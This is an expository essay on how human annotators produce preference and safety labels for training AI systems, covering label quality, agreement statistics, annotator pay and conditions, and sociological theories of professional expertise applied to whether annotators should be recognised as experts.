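# Annotators as experts: professional recognition and the quality of AI feedback labels

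## What AI feedback labels are, who makes them and what makes them good

AI feedback labels are human judgements about the output of an AI system that developers use to train or test the system. A preference label is a judgement that one model answer is better than another. A safety label is a judgement of whether a prompt or an answer is harmful, or how harmful it is. Annotators are people paid to make these judgements or to write material for the same purpose. The requester is the company or research team that commissions the labels and sets the instructions.

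Some requesters recruit lawyers and scientists as annotators and pay them as experts, while others send similar work to anonymous people on an open website. Reported pay ranges from about $1 to $400 an hour. One question is whether annotators deserve recognition as experts, whether through title, pay, credit, a say in the instructions or weight when they disagree. Another is whether recognition would improve the labels, which depends on what makes a label good.

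### How a label is made and used

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes its output fluent, but its answers may still be useless, rude or dangerous. Nobody can write a formula for the answer people want, so developers collect comparisons of answers instead. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

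*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual three stages. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then produces several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Companies repeat these stages, revising prompts and safety policies as they go.

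Most companies that collect these labels keep the details private, but the chip company NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of one large collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, had two different models answer each one, and asked three to five annotators to judge independently which answer was better. The scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and had no zero. Annotators could choose a separate option if neither answer was valid. Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and the finished dataset holds 40,476 comparisons.

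Early instructions could be very short. *Value Imprint* (2024) describes annotators choosing whichever answer was more "helpful and harmless". The HelpSteer3 guidelines run to several pages and rank the reasons for preferring an answer, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and simplicity of language normally only break ties. In one example about the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain as the winner but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked who won.

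The requester then has to turn several opinions into one label, a step known as adjudication. Wang and colleagues dropped any item that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores that were closest together. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the item; otherwise they took the average and rounded it to a whole number. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The first three scores are closest together, so the label is −2, meaning that the first answer is better, and it doesn't show that two annotators preferred the second answer. Other requesters take a majority vote or let a reviewer decide.

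These labels usually come through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches. The first weeks are spent largely on calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early data than the later data.

Training a reward model on the result is simple in principle. The model r gives a score to any answer y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the scores until they reproduce the annotators' choices as well as possible under this rule, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states in its standard form:

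P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, there is an even chance that a person prefers the first. If the first answer scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the labels don't show whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, a label can be sound even when both answers are wrong. The reward model then scores answers that no annotator has seen, so a habit that annotators share, such as preferring long answers, can pass into the finished system.

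Safety labels are often a yes or no about a single answer. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on assistants that handle personal information, annotators chose the better of two answers, marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and explained their marks in their own words. Typically only two people judged each prompt. The researchers used these annotations as a source of reward in training.

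Developers also use the same judgements to test models. To check the effect of a training method, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had three non-expert annotators compare 150 pairs of anonymous answers, with ties allowed, and took the majority view. Google distinguishes testing from training. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a spokesperson said its raters help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Raters can still affect models indirectly when a company uses their measurements to decide what to change.

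A language model can also make the comparisons, as an AI judge. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse. Leading companies still buy human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage.

### Who the annotators are

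*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, separates general annotators from "expert" ones but notes that both technically do the same type of work. A more useful division is by how requesters hire annotators, into crowdworkers, staff of outsourcing firms and credentialed experts.

Crowdworkers take tasks one at a time through an open online platform, usually without a credential check. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Egyptian users of platforms such as Appen, Clickworker and Microsoft's UHRS. Respondents earned on average $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month, in a country where the minimum wage is about $147 a month, and three in four needed the money to pay their bills. Many had incomes that varied widely from month to month, and one said an intermediary had held their earnings for 39 days before passing them on.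 Seventy per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and some believed that hiding a degree improved their chances of getting work. The survey also covers tasks other than AI feedback, such as transcription, app testing and clicking "like", so its figures indicate general working conditions rather than the pay for a preference label.

Some annotators work for outsourcing firms that serve one or a few large clients. The best-known recent case is GlobalLogic, whose American workers rate and rewrite the output of Google's AI products. Workers told the Guardian that starting pay was $16 an hour for "generalist raters" and $21 for "super raters", according to reporting reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The workers' own pay survey, which appears in Alphabet Workers Union's *globallogic pay parity*, found super raters,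 including writers and teachers, earning from $20 to $30 for the same role. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, full-time super raters at first earned $28 to $32, and GlobalLogic later brought in new people through third parties at $18 to $22. Pay varies more by location than by job title. The Nation (2025) compares the American wages with those of Kenyan contractors who, as Time revealed in 2023, had identified violent and abusive content for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour.

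Credentialed experts get the work because of a degree, a licence or a professional career. Developers pay them more because a layperson may be unable to tell a correct specialist answer from a plausible one. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 do much of the recruiting. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates reaching $150 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people take home. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

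Conditions can be as unstable as on the crowd platforms. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Many of them write rubrics (lists of criteria that a good answer must meet), ideal answers, and questions too hard for the current model. One former journalist's first project stopped two days after she joined; a later, nearly identical one paid $8 an hour less. Software timed the work to the second. When a retail specialist's time allowance per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she switched the timer off and asked chatbots for help, which the data companies strictly forbid. In such cases, the requester pays for expert judgement but receives work done partly by chatbots.

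The groups overlap. Wang and colleagues required software engineering experience for their coding annotators, and 15 per cent of that pool was in Egypt. Their vendor, Scale AI, sets pay partly by skill and partly by the local cost of living, so low pay is weak evidence that an annotator is unskilled.

### Four meanings of "label quality"

When a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a program runs or what a sum comes to, a good label is an accurate one. Requesters check accuracy by comparing labels with a gold label, the one treated as correct. The gold label may come from an automatic test, a specialist, a vote or the requester's own staff, and these sources are not equally trustworthy. If the gold label is wrong, an annotator who answers correctly is marked wrong. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) writes that human labels can no longer serve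 as an unquestioned gold standard, because AI judges now match or exceed human reliability on several kinds of text evaluation.

A second sense of quality is inter-rater agreement, the extent to which annotators give the same item the same label.

Quality can also mean fit with the requester's policy, and a thoughtful annotator may do badly by that standard. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required annotators to flag any request for unsafe content, whatever the user's purpose. One of their examples is a novelist who asks what the hero could use to build a makeshift bomb. An annotator may well be right that the novelist means no harm, but if she leaves the flag off, her label is still bad by the requester's standard. The guidelines also had annotators flag and skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice. Although NVIDIA made a point of hiring specialists for the collection, it deliberately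 excluded the fields that doctors and lawyers are best qualified to judge.

Some prompts have no checkable answer, such as which of two stories is more engaging. A label for such a prompt may count as good if it accurately reflects what some population thinks, and the requester has to specify which population. In HelpSteer3's general pool, 57 per cent of annotators were in the United States and another 28 per cent in Britain and Canada, against under 3 per cent in India, so even a perfect record of the pool's taste would represent the world's poorly. Filtering makes the labels less representative still, because it removes items on which annotators disagreed widely as probably "overly subjective", and the public may disagree on those items too. Some researchers would keep the full spread of answers as information. A requester who wants a clean signal for a reward model has reason to delete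 it, but doing so makes the labels a less faithful record of opinion.

### Why agreement can mislead

A requester can compute agreement without knowing the right answer or consulting the public, which makes it a convenient measure. It needs careful reading. Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 answers into safe and unsafe. Each calls 80 of them safe, and they give the same label to 80 of the 100. Those figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

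| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: safe** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **First annotator: unsafe** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Eighty per cent sounds respectable. But two people who labelled at random, each saying "safe" four times in five, would both say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They would agree 68 per cent of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, takes the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

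κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.375 is weak. In the table, each annotator flagged 20 answers as unsafe, but the other agreed with only half of those flags. Overall agreement is still high because both annotators called most answers safe. Overall agreement is even more misleading when harms are rarer. If each annotator calls 95 of 100 answers safe and they agree on 90 of those, they agree on no unsafe answers, and kappa is about −0.05.

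Kappa is also flawed, because it depends on how common each label is as well as on how consistently people judge. If each annotator had called half the answers safe, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. James discusses this as the kappa paradox and describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.71.

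Filtering the data can change an agreement score more than the choice of formula does. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones, of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. They calculated both figures after removing outlying scores and contested items. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 on the same statistic for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another collection, MultiPref. The filtering very probably explains most of the gap between 0.878 and 0.389. If so, the higher figure describes the labels NVIDIA kept, and a buyer can learn little from it about how often the annotators agreed before filtering.

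Even a well-chosen agreement figure does not measure accuracy. Suppose that 15 of the 70 answers both annotators passed as safe contained dangerous dosage advice that neither recognised. Kappa would still be 0.375. Disagreement does limit accuracy. If every answer has a correct label, one of the two must be wrong on each of the 20 disputed answers, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent. But they could both be wrong on all the answers they agree on. James lists several bad reasons for agreement. Guidelines may be too crude, or biased. Tight deadlines push annotators towards the same superficial judgement. Experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and share a blind spot.

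## How sociologists explain professional expertise

When annotators disagree and nobody can check the answer, requesters usually rely on degrees, licences or job titles to decide whose judgement to trust. Sociologists have argued for decades about what these markers show. Some hold that society gives them to people who are already competent. Others hold that occupations win them in contests over work and income, and that competence only partly decides the outcome.

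### Professions as a list of attributes

In the mid-twentieth century, many sociologists defined a profession by listing what doctors and lawyers had in common. In the textbook definition, as Abbott (1998) describes it in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, members of a profession apply esoteric knowledge to particular cases, train formally, pass an entry examination, follow a code of ethics and mostly work independently, for fees that clients owe whether or not the work succeeds. Textbooks called nursing, teaching, social work and librarianship "semi-professions" because their members worked for bureaucracies and used knowledge that some sociologists thought less esoteric.

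The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave a reason for the list. A patient can't easily tell a necessary operation from an unnecessary one, so an ordinary market protects patients badly. A society therefore has reason to reserve such work for people who have both technical knowledge and a commitment to put the client first, known as the service ideal. On this view, people get called experts because they know something that others need and can't judge for themselves, and because others have reason to believe they won't exploit that advantage.

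Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence in how occupations become professions. People begin to do the work full time. They set up a training school, which eventually joins a university. They then form an association, press for a law that protects their title or their work, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics. Not every occupation followed this order, and Wilensky attributed the exceptions to the kind of power struggles common to all occupations.

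Wilensky expected very few other occupations to gain the authority of medicine or law. In a 1980 retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic*, he wrote that his most original idea concerned the kind of knowledge an occupation has. Its claim to exclusive authority is weak if that knowledge is so general that lay people feel they already have it, or so narrow and specific that somebody can easily program it. The claim is strongest when members learn partly from books and partly from supervised practice, where they pick up an intuitive understanding that books don't contain. Many leaders of professional associations read his earlier article and asked him how to achieve professional status, but he resisted the invitation to advise them.

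Freidson (2001), in *Professionalism*, kept the familiar attributes of a profession but organised them around who controls the work. He used three ideal types, deliberately simplified models for comparison with real cases. Consumers control the work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work under professionalism. His model of professionalism has five parts: theoretical knowledge that calls for discretion, a division of labour that the occupation negotiates for itself, a labour market closed to people without the occupation's credential, training that its members control, and an ideology that puts good work above income.

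The parts depend on one another, as Freidson explained in *Theory and the Professions* (1989). An occupation can't sustain its own training unless the people it trains can make a living, so it has to keep untrained competitors out, usually with a certificate. Its members also need the sole right to supervise and evaluate the work, since a manager who judged it by other criteria would in effect control it. University training also helps a profession produce its own innovations, because its full-time teachers have time for research. Crafts, whose workers learn mainly on the job, have to keep defending themselves against innovations by outsiders.

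### Occupational closure

The attributes describe an established profession, but they don't explain how an occupation acquires them. Larson took up that question in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She recalls in *Professions Today* (2018) that her interest began with poorly paid architects who could lose their jobs from one day to the next and still thought it "unprofessional" to join a union. Most of the literature she then read repeated that professions were special without explaining how they had become so.

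Larson's explanation centres on occupational closure, the restriction of an occupation to people who hold a qualification that its members control. In nineteenth-century England and the United States, practitioners in several fields faced unregulated competition. Reformers among them began what she calls a professional project, an organised effort to turn scarce knowledge into scarce, well-rewarded positions. They standardised training so that buyers could tell their services from their rivals'. They also had to offer recruits a protected market, because otherwise nobody would have chosen the longer and harder training. Only the state could guarantee that protection, so the reformers had to persuade officials and the public that their services were better than their competitors'.

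Larson's comparison of medicine with engineering is her best evidence that knowledge alone did not decide which professions succeeded. Nineteenth-century engineers had at least as strong a claim to a scientific basis for their work as doctors did. But engineers depended on large, powerful employers, while doctors treated individual patients who were not organised. Doctors also shared a base in the hospital and offered a service that people of every class wanted. Conventional doctors competed with homeopaths for patients, and according to Larson they did not win by demonstrating superior knowledge. She also cites Matthew Ramsey's comparative history of medical monopoly, which found that a strong state could grant a profession privileges before its members had proved any technical superiority.

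These histories are strong evidence that recognition doesn't simply reward competence, but they don't show that competence is irrelevant. By Larson's own account, medicine secured its protected market when doctors had some effective techniques to show, after they had finally accepted the discoveries of bacteriology.

Larson later criticised her own book for treating each profession as united from the start and for ignoring that the classic professions were mostly male and mostly white. In Germany, primary school teachers tried to raise their status through training, as secondary school teachers had, but the predominance of women in primary teaching blocked the attempt. Abbott thinks the textbook distinction between professions and semi-professions probably depends above all on whether men or women do the work. If so, the same training can bring different amounts of recognition depending on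 who receives it.

Freidson agreed that a profession holds something close to a monopoly, and asked how people with so little power could obtain one. Workers have only their knowledge and skill, which give them influence only if other people believe the work is valuable. They therefore need an association to speak for them and to persuade the state. Its leaders typically argue that the work is unusually valuable, that amateurs would do it dangerously, that lay people can't judge its quality, and that members care more about clients than about money. Freidson thought that professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims. He still rejected the view that a profession is just another trade, because that view ignores real differences in knowledge, training and working conditions. He also pointed out that even the willingness to serve the public depends on conditions such as a reasonably secure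 income.

Professionals can also have prestige without much control over their work. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, who found that lawyers in large corporate firms had more prestige than lawyers serving individuals and small businesses, but less power over their clients. A few rich, well-organised clients can dictate how their lawyers work. Recognition through pay and status therefore doesn't guarantee experts a say over their work. Their say also depends on how many buyers they have and how powerful those buyers are.

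### Abbott on competition between occupations

Larson studied occupations one at a time as they sought protection. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that nobody can explain one profession's rise without looking at the occupations that compete with it for the same work. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted claim to be the one that handles a given kind of problem. When one occupation gains jurisdiction, another usually loses it or has to share it.

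Abbott describes many professions competing over work at the same time in the early twentieth-century United States. Psychiatrists left the mental hospitals and took over outpatients whom neurologists had treated. Some also claimed that the mental health system should replace criminal justice, which brought them into conflict with lawyers. Lawyers lost title guarantee work to insurance companies but took over bill collecting. They also competed with accountants over who could advise on the new income tax, and neither profession won. The clergy helped create social work, but social workers then rejected them as amateurs.

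Abbott also uses this history to argue against Wilensky's sequence of steps. He writes that "there is no escalator", though people imagine professionalisation as one that carries an occupation from school to association to licence to respect. A licence doesn't protect an occupation when new knowledge changes the work, when a rival takes part of it away, or when the work comes to need so much capital that large organisations take it over.

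To explain why some claims to a type of work are stronger than others, Abbott's 1988 book divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the practitioner turns a client's trouble into a problem that the profession recognises. In 1910, for example, a neurologist might have attributed a man's sleeplessness and constant fear to exhausted nerves, a clergyman to a troubled conscience and a psychiatrist to a neurosis. Each diagnosis implied a different treatment, provided by a different person. Inference is the reasoning a practitioner needs when the step from diagnosis to treatment isn't obvious.

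The amount of inference a job requires affects how easily others can take it over. If a fixed rule links diagnosis to treatment, a cheaper worker or a machine can follow it. If every case needs long reasoning that practitioners can't explain, clients and officials begin to doubt that the method works. Wilensky had reached much the same conclusion about knowledge that is too specific or too vague, but Abbott tied it to rivals who are ready to take over the work.

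Abstract knowledge helps occupations compete because their members can use a general theory to redefine other people's problems as their own, which skill at a single task doesn't let them do. Psychiatrists could claim jurisdiction over crime because their theory of the mind was broad enough for them to describe a crime as a symptom. Abstract knowledge also impresses the public. Abbott argues that people wrongly assume that the theory taught in universities is continuous with everyday practice, so they take impressive theory as a sign of effective work. An occupation can therefore gain standing from research that has little bearing on how well its members handle ordinary cases.

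Occupations claim control over tasks before legislators and courts, in public opinion and in the workplace, but they don't always win full control. An occupation may control a task completely, supervise another occupation that does it (as doctors supervise nurses), divide the work with another, or only advise. Clear legal boundaries between occupations often blur in the workplace. Abbott observes that subordinates in busy organisations learn a practical version of the profession's knowledge and do tasks that officially belong to their superiors, while the public still believes that the professionals do them.

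Experts also compete with expertise built into objects or organisations. People have used printed forms to avoid lawyers for centuries, and calculating machines have replaced human workers since the late nineteenth century. In 1998, Abbott thought organisations were the greater threat, because objects had taken over only the most routine work and experts had often controlled those objects. Language models that grade answers do work that goes well beyond the routine tasks he had in mind.

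According to Abbott, the people called experts on a problem are the members of whichever occupation currently has jurisdiction over it. Jurisdiction can shift in a few years without anyone becoming more or less skilled.

### Professionalism as an employer's language

The British sociologist Julia Evetts noticed that employers had begun to offer workers professional standing, which the accounts so far assume workers seek for themselves. She contrasts occupational professionalism, in which practitioners set the standards and answer to colleagues, with organisational professionalism, in which managers tell employees to be professional and define what that means through targets, standard procedures and performance reviews. This appeal works because people still associate the word "professional" with dedication and trust. Workers who want to deserve the label may accept heavier demands and monitor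 their own conduct.

Larson describes related research from the 1990s by Valerie Fournier and Gerard Hanlon, who saw professionalism as a means of control in organisations with leaner budgets, growing caseloads or demanding clients. Paul Adler is more hopeful and finds cooperative communities of knowledge workers that form from below and that managers can assist. Larson's own later work on American school teachers suggests that public respect is not enough to win autonomy at work. Teachers are highly esteemed but have often failed to win it, and their gains have depended much more on their unions' political power than on credentials.

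By Evetts's distinction, being called a professional is weak evidence of authority unless we know who is using the word and what comes with it. For example, a company can call its workers experts and still make every decision about how they work.

### Expertise without a profession

By the 1990s many sociologists of science wrote about expertise mainly as a label that people attach to one another. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept much of the research behind this approach but object that if researchers can identify the experts only after a dispute is over, they can't help anyone who has to choose advisers during it. Collins and Evans therefore treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience of a specialised practice and may have even if nobody acknowledges it.

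Some sociologists of science distinguish three levels of expertise, based on their own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist arrives in a laboratory at the first level, with no expertise in its science. After long immersion, the sociologist may have interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. The third level, contributory expertise, is enough to contribute to the field.

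Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater ran off the fells. After decades of farming near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, they also had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. To use the farmers' knowledge, the scientists would have had to learn enough about hill farming to understand it, but the farmers would not have had to learn radiation science. A sympathetic scientist speaking for the farmers might have got a better hearing.

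Collins and Evans refuse to call the farmers "lay experts". They see the farmers as experts without certificates, and think such people form small specialist groups rather than being spread throughout the public. Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert, since a person may spend years lying in bed in the morning without gaining a skill that others lack. By the same reasoning, scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. On other subjects, Collins and Evans would count them as ordinary citizens, who have a right to take part in the political side of a decision.

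Collins and Evans suggest that critics who have interactional expertise but couldn't have made the work themselves may judge art better than artists do, because art is for people to experience. In science, they think the people who do the work are probably the better judges. In any job that consists of judging other people's output, the right choice of judge therefore depends on what the output is for.

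Collins and Evans can say who is competent within an accepted field, but not why a field deserves acceptance, which is often what rival occupations are fighting about. A practised astrologer has a skill that outsiders can't imitate, yet Collins and Evans would not let astrologers advise on technical decisions. They admit that they can offer little defence of this except that astrology is not continuous with recognised science, and that they prefer to live in a society that values science.

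Sociologists help to explain how recognition of expertise goes wrong. Outsiders who can't assess a technical claim look instead at whether the speaker has suitable experience, belongs to the right networks and seems honest, and whether they have something to gain. Collins and Evans call this ability "discrimination". It often works, but it favours people who look like experts to those judging them.

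In *For a Sociology of Expertise* (2013), Gil Eyal attributes expertise to a network rather than to an individual. He distinguishes experts, who compete for control of a task, from expertise, which is everything needed to accomplish it. The network includes skilled people, instruments, concepts, institutions and the cooperation of the people the task concerns. A skilled person cut off from it may be able to do very little.

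Eyal studied the rise in autism diagnoses. After large institutions for children with intellectual disabilities began to close, parents, therapists, researchers and activists developed new ways of assessing and treating children. Parents filled in diagnostic checklists and carried out therapy at home. According to The Society Pages' *Learning to See the Spectrum*, Eyal argues that the relationships among those involved changed and doctors came to take parents' observations more seriously, but the experts did not acquire new knowledge or skills.

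Eyal's case does not fit easily with theories of closure, which hold that an occupation gains by keeping others out, because the network grew more powerful when specialists let parents in. Eyal also disagrees with Collins and Evans about where to look for expertise. Collins and Evans would ask whether a parent has mastered a specialised practice, while Eyal would ask what a clinician with the right tools and concepts can do with the parent's observations.

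### Technicians and the credit for skilled work

These disagreements all appear in the history of laboratory technicians. In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), Steven Shapin studied the assistants of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher. Paid assistants built and operated much of Boyle's equipment, watched the experiments and wrote down the results. Boyle's reports seldom name these assistants and tend to mention them when something has gone wrong. In the late 1670s, Denis Papin did most of the work for one series of experiments, using an air pump he had designed, and wrote much of the account. Boyle published the book under his own name, although he acknowledged Papin's part in the preface.

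Seventeenth-century readers trusted a gentleman's testimony because his income made him independent. They distrusted the testimony of servants, including Boyle's paid assistants, because servants depended on their masters for wages. Shapin doesn't think Boyle doubted his assistants' skill.

*In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), by Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky, describes a milder version in modern biology laboratories. Technicians turned cells and other physical materials into data that scientists could use. They handled these materials every day and so knew why a procedure failed. Scientists relied on them to fix it but kept the higher status.

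A defender of the older view can reply that the scientists had earned their rank, because choosing the question, interpreting the data and taking responsibility for the conclusion also require competence, and a technician may lack the theory to do them. This is true of many laboratories, but it fits Papin poorly because he also did much of the thinking. Larson's approach focuses on the employer's power over what appears in print, and Abbott's on the difference between who does a task and who officially owns it. Collins and Evans would say that Papin was an expert whatever his readers believed. Eyal would say that crediting any one person with the result leaves out most of what produced it.

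These cases show that competence is not enough to win recognition. An occupation can also win a good deal of recognition before its members are very competent, as medicine did in the nineteenth century. The cases can't show how often competence and recognition differ, because sociologists tend to study occupations where they do. A licensed surgeon is still a much safer choice than an unlicensed one. The struggle for recognition doesn't explain everything either. Larson accepts that the kind of knowledge mattered, Freidson's associations have to make claims that others will believe, and Abbott's professions lose work when someone else's methods prove better.

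On the most defensible reading, competence helps people claim expertise, while organisation, law, social rank and the power of buyers affect whether the claim succeeds. How much each factor matters probably varies by job. Competence should matter more, relative to social signs, where clients can see results quickly. Histories of whole occupations can't easily separate these effects because skill, pay and status usually change together. Experiments can separate them by assigning status at random and holding skill constant.

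If recognition mainly follows competence, an overlooked worker should be able to change people's minds with a fair test or a public record of good work. But if it mainly follows power, a better record will achieve little until workers organise or become hard to replace.

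## The view that annotators are experts whose skill goes unrecognised

Many researchers who study data work think annotators are already experts and that AI developers fail to recognise this. In their view, annotators spend more time with the data than anyone else and their judgements shape the finished system, yet requesters treat them as interchangeable and seldom ask what they know. Boyle's readers made a similar mistake when they discounted what his paid assistants had seen because the assistants depended on him for wages. The researchers argue that overlooking annotators' expertise is unfair and makes the data worse.

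*Everybody knows what a pothole is* (Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon, 2025) connects this treatment to that of the people who operated calculating machines in the nineteenth century. The operators were often unmarried women, whom employers could pay less than men. They had to enter numbers, pull levers and check results with constant attention, but employers stopped regarding calculation as intelligent work once a machine was involved. Bennett and colleagues see the same pattern in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures labelled by crowdworkers. Its creators presented checking a label as work that took little thought, which implied that any annotator could replace any other.

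In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) invited journalists and activists to workshops to label news reports of violence against women and discuss the labels together. The researchers regard annotation as a way of making sense of material, which takes deliberation and cultural knowledge. They wanted to show how such collaboration could work, and did not test whether it produced more accurate labels.

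### How requesters pick "good" workers

For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with a class of graduate students to interview 52 requesters, people who had commissioned tasks on crowd platforms to build or test AI systems. Thirty-eight had done so for research and 14 for commercial products. Most had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters know almost nothing about the people doing the tasks. Rothschild and colleagues call crowdworkers "domain experts" because the people who collect and label a dataset know it best. They might notice, for example, that some group of people hardly appears in it.

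Few of the requesters thought of annotators as experts. Many assumed, usually without evidence, that their workers were "the general public". They gave the workers little thought when they were satisfied with the data, and nobody in the 52 interviews described an individual worker as good. They blamed disappointing data on "bad actors" who clicked at random for the money.

To keep bad actors out, requesters used what Rothschild and colleagues call proxies, rough tests of who a worker is or how well they perform. Some admitted only native speakers of English, or only people in English-speaking countries. Many set a minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that other requesters had accepted. One thought 95 per cent was good, while others required 98 or 99. The minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. After the work came in, requesters checked typing speed,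 time taken and suspicious patterns of answers. They also planted trick questions to catch inattentive workers, and workers called one requester an "evil genius" because the questions were so hard. Some requesters compared each answer with the majority's or with their own, and some went by instinct.

Rothschild and colleagues object that these proxies are neither reliable nor valid. Each requester applies the same idea differently, so a worker may pass one requester's test of English and fail another's. The proxies can also measure the wrong thing. Someone who draws boxes around objects in images all day will be much faster than a requester who has drawn a few for practice, so a minimum time limit excludes the most practised workers. A requester who rejects answers that differ from the majority's may throw out the one worker who noticed something the others missed. Approval ratings can also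 fall because a requester rejected good work to avoid paying for it, and the worker must then take very low-paid tasks to rebuild the rating.

Data from another project partly test two of these proxies. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and logged the time of every label. The students spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on, which supports the complaint about time limits. But two of the three gave longer runs of the same label in the later batches, when agreement was lowest, so requesters who look for repetitive answers may be detecting a real loss of care.

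Rothschild and colleagues' claim that proxies harm the data rests on reasoning about how proxies work, since they did not compare data collected with and without them. One proxy is the "Master" badge. Amazon gives it to some workers and charges requesters extra to hire them. One requester they interviewed had done a cost analysis and found it cheaper overall to pay for Masters because their results were so much better, though others thought the badge meant little. The case against proxies is strongest for time limits and majority rules, which can penalise skill directly. It is weaker for measures of past performance, which are crude but may still pick out better workers.

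### Field workers and content moderators

A recognised qualification doesn't always protect people from having their skill overlooked. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists to create their datasets, but treated them as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because the job leaves no room for the experts' knowledge. They want developers to design datasets and models with these experts.

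Even though radiologists have a medical credential that most crowdworkers lack, developers could still reduce their part to filling in a dataset. However, the interviews record the developers' opinions and can't show how often careless work caused bad data. In *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors*, McLellan and Eyre make a similar argument about agricultural research, where distant scientists design household surveys and hire supposedly unskilled field officers to carry them out. They argue that this harms the data and devalues the officers' work.

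Workers themselves make a broader claim in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, some of whom are officers of the African Content Moderators Union. They surveyed 81 people, nearly all of them current or former content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a social media site. Only 21 had labelled data as a separate task. Most of those who gave a location were in Kenya. Most of those who reported their pay earned $500 a month or less, compared with a national average of $590. Of the 62 who reported their hours, 38 worked more than eight a day.

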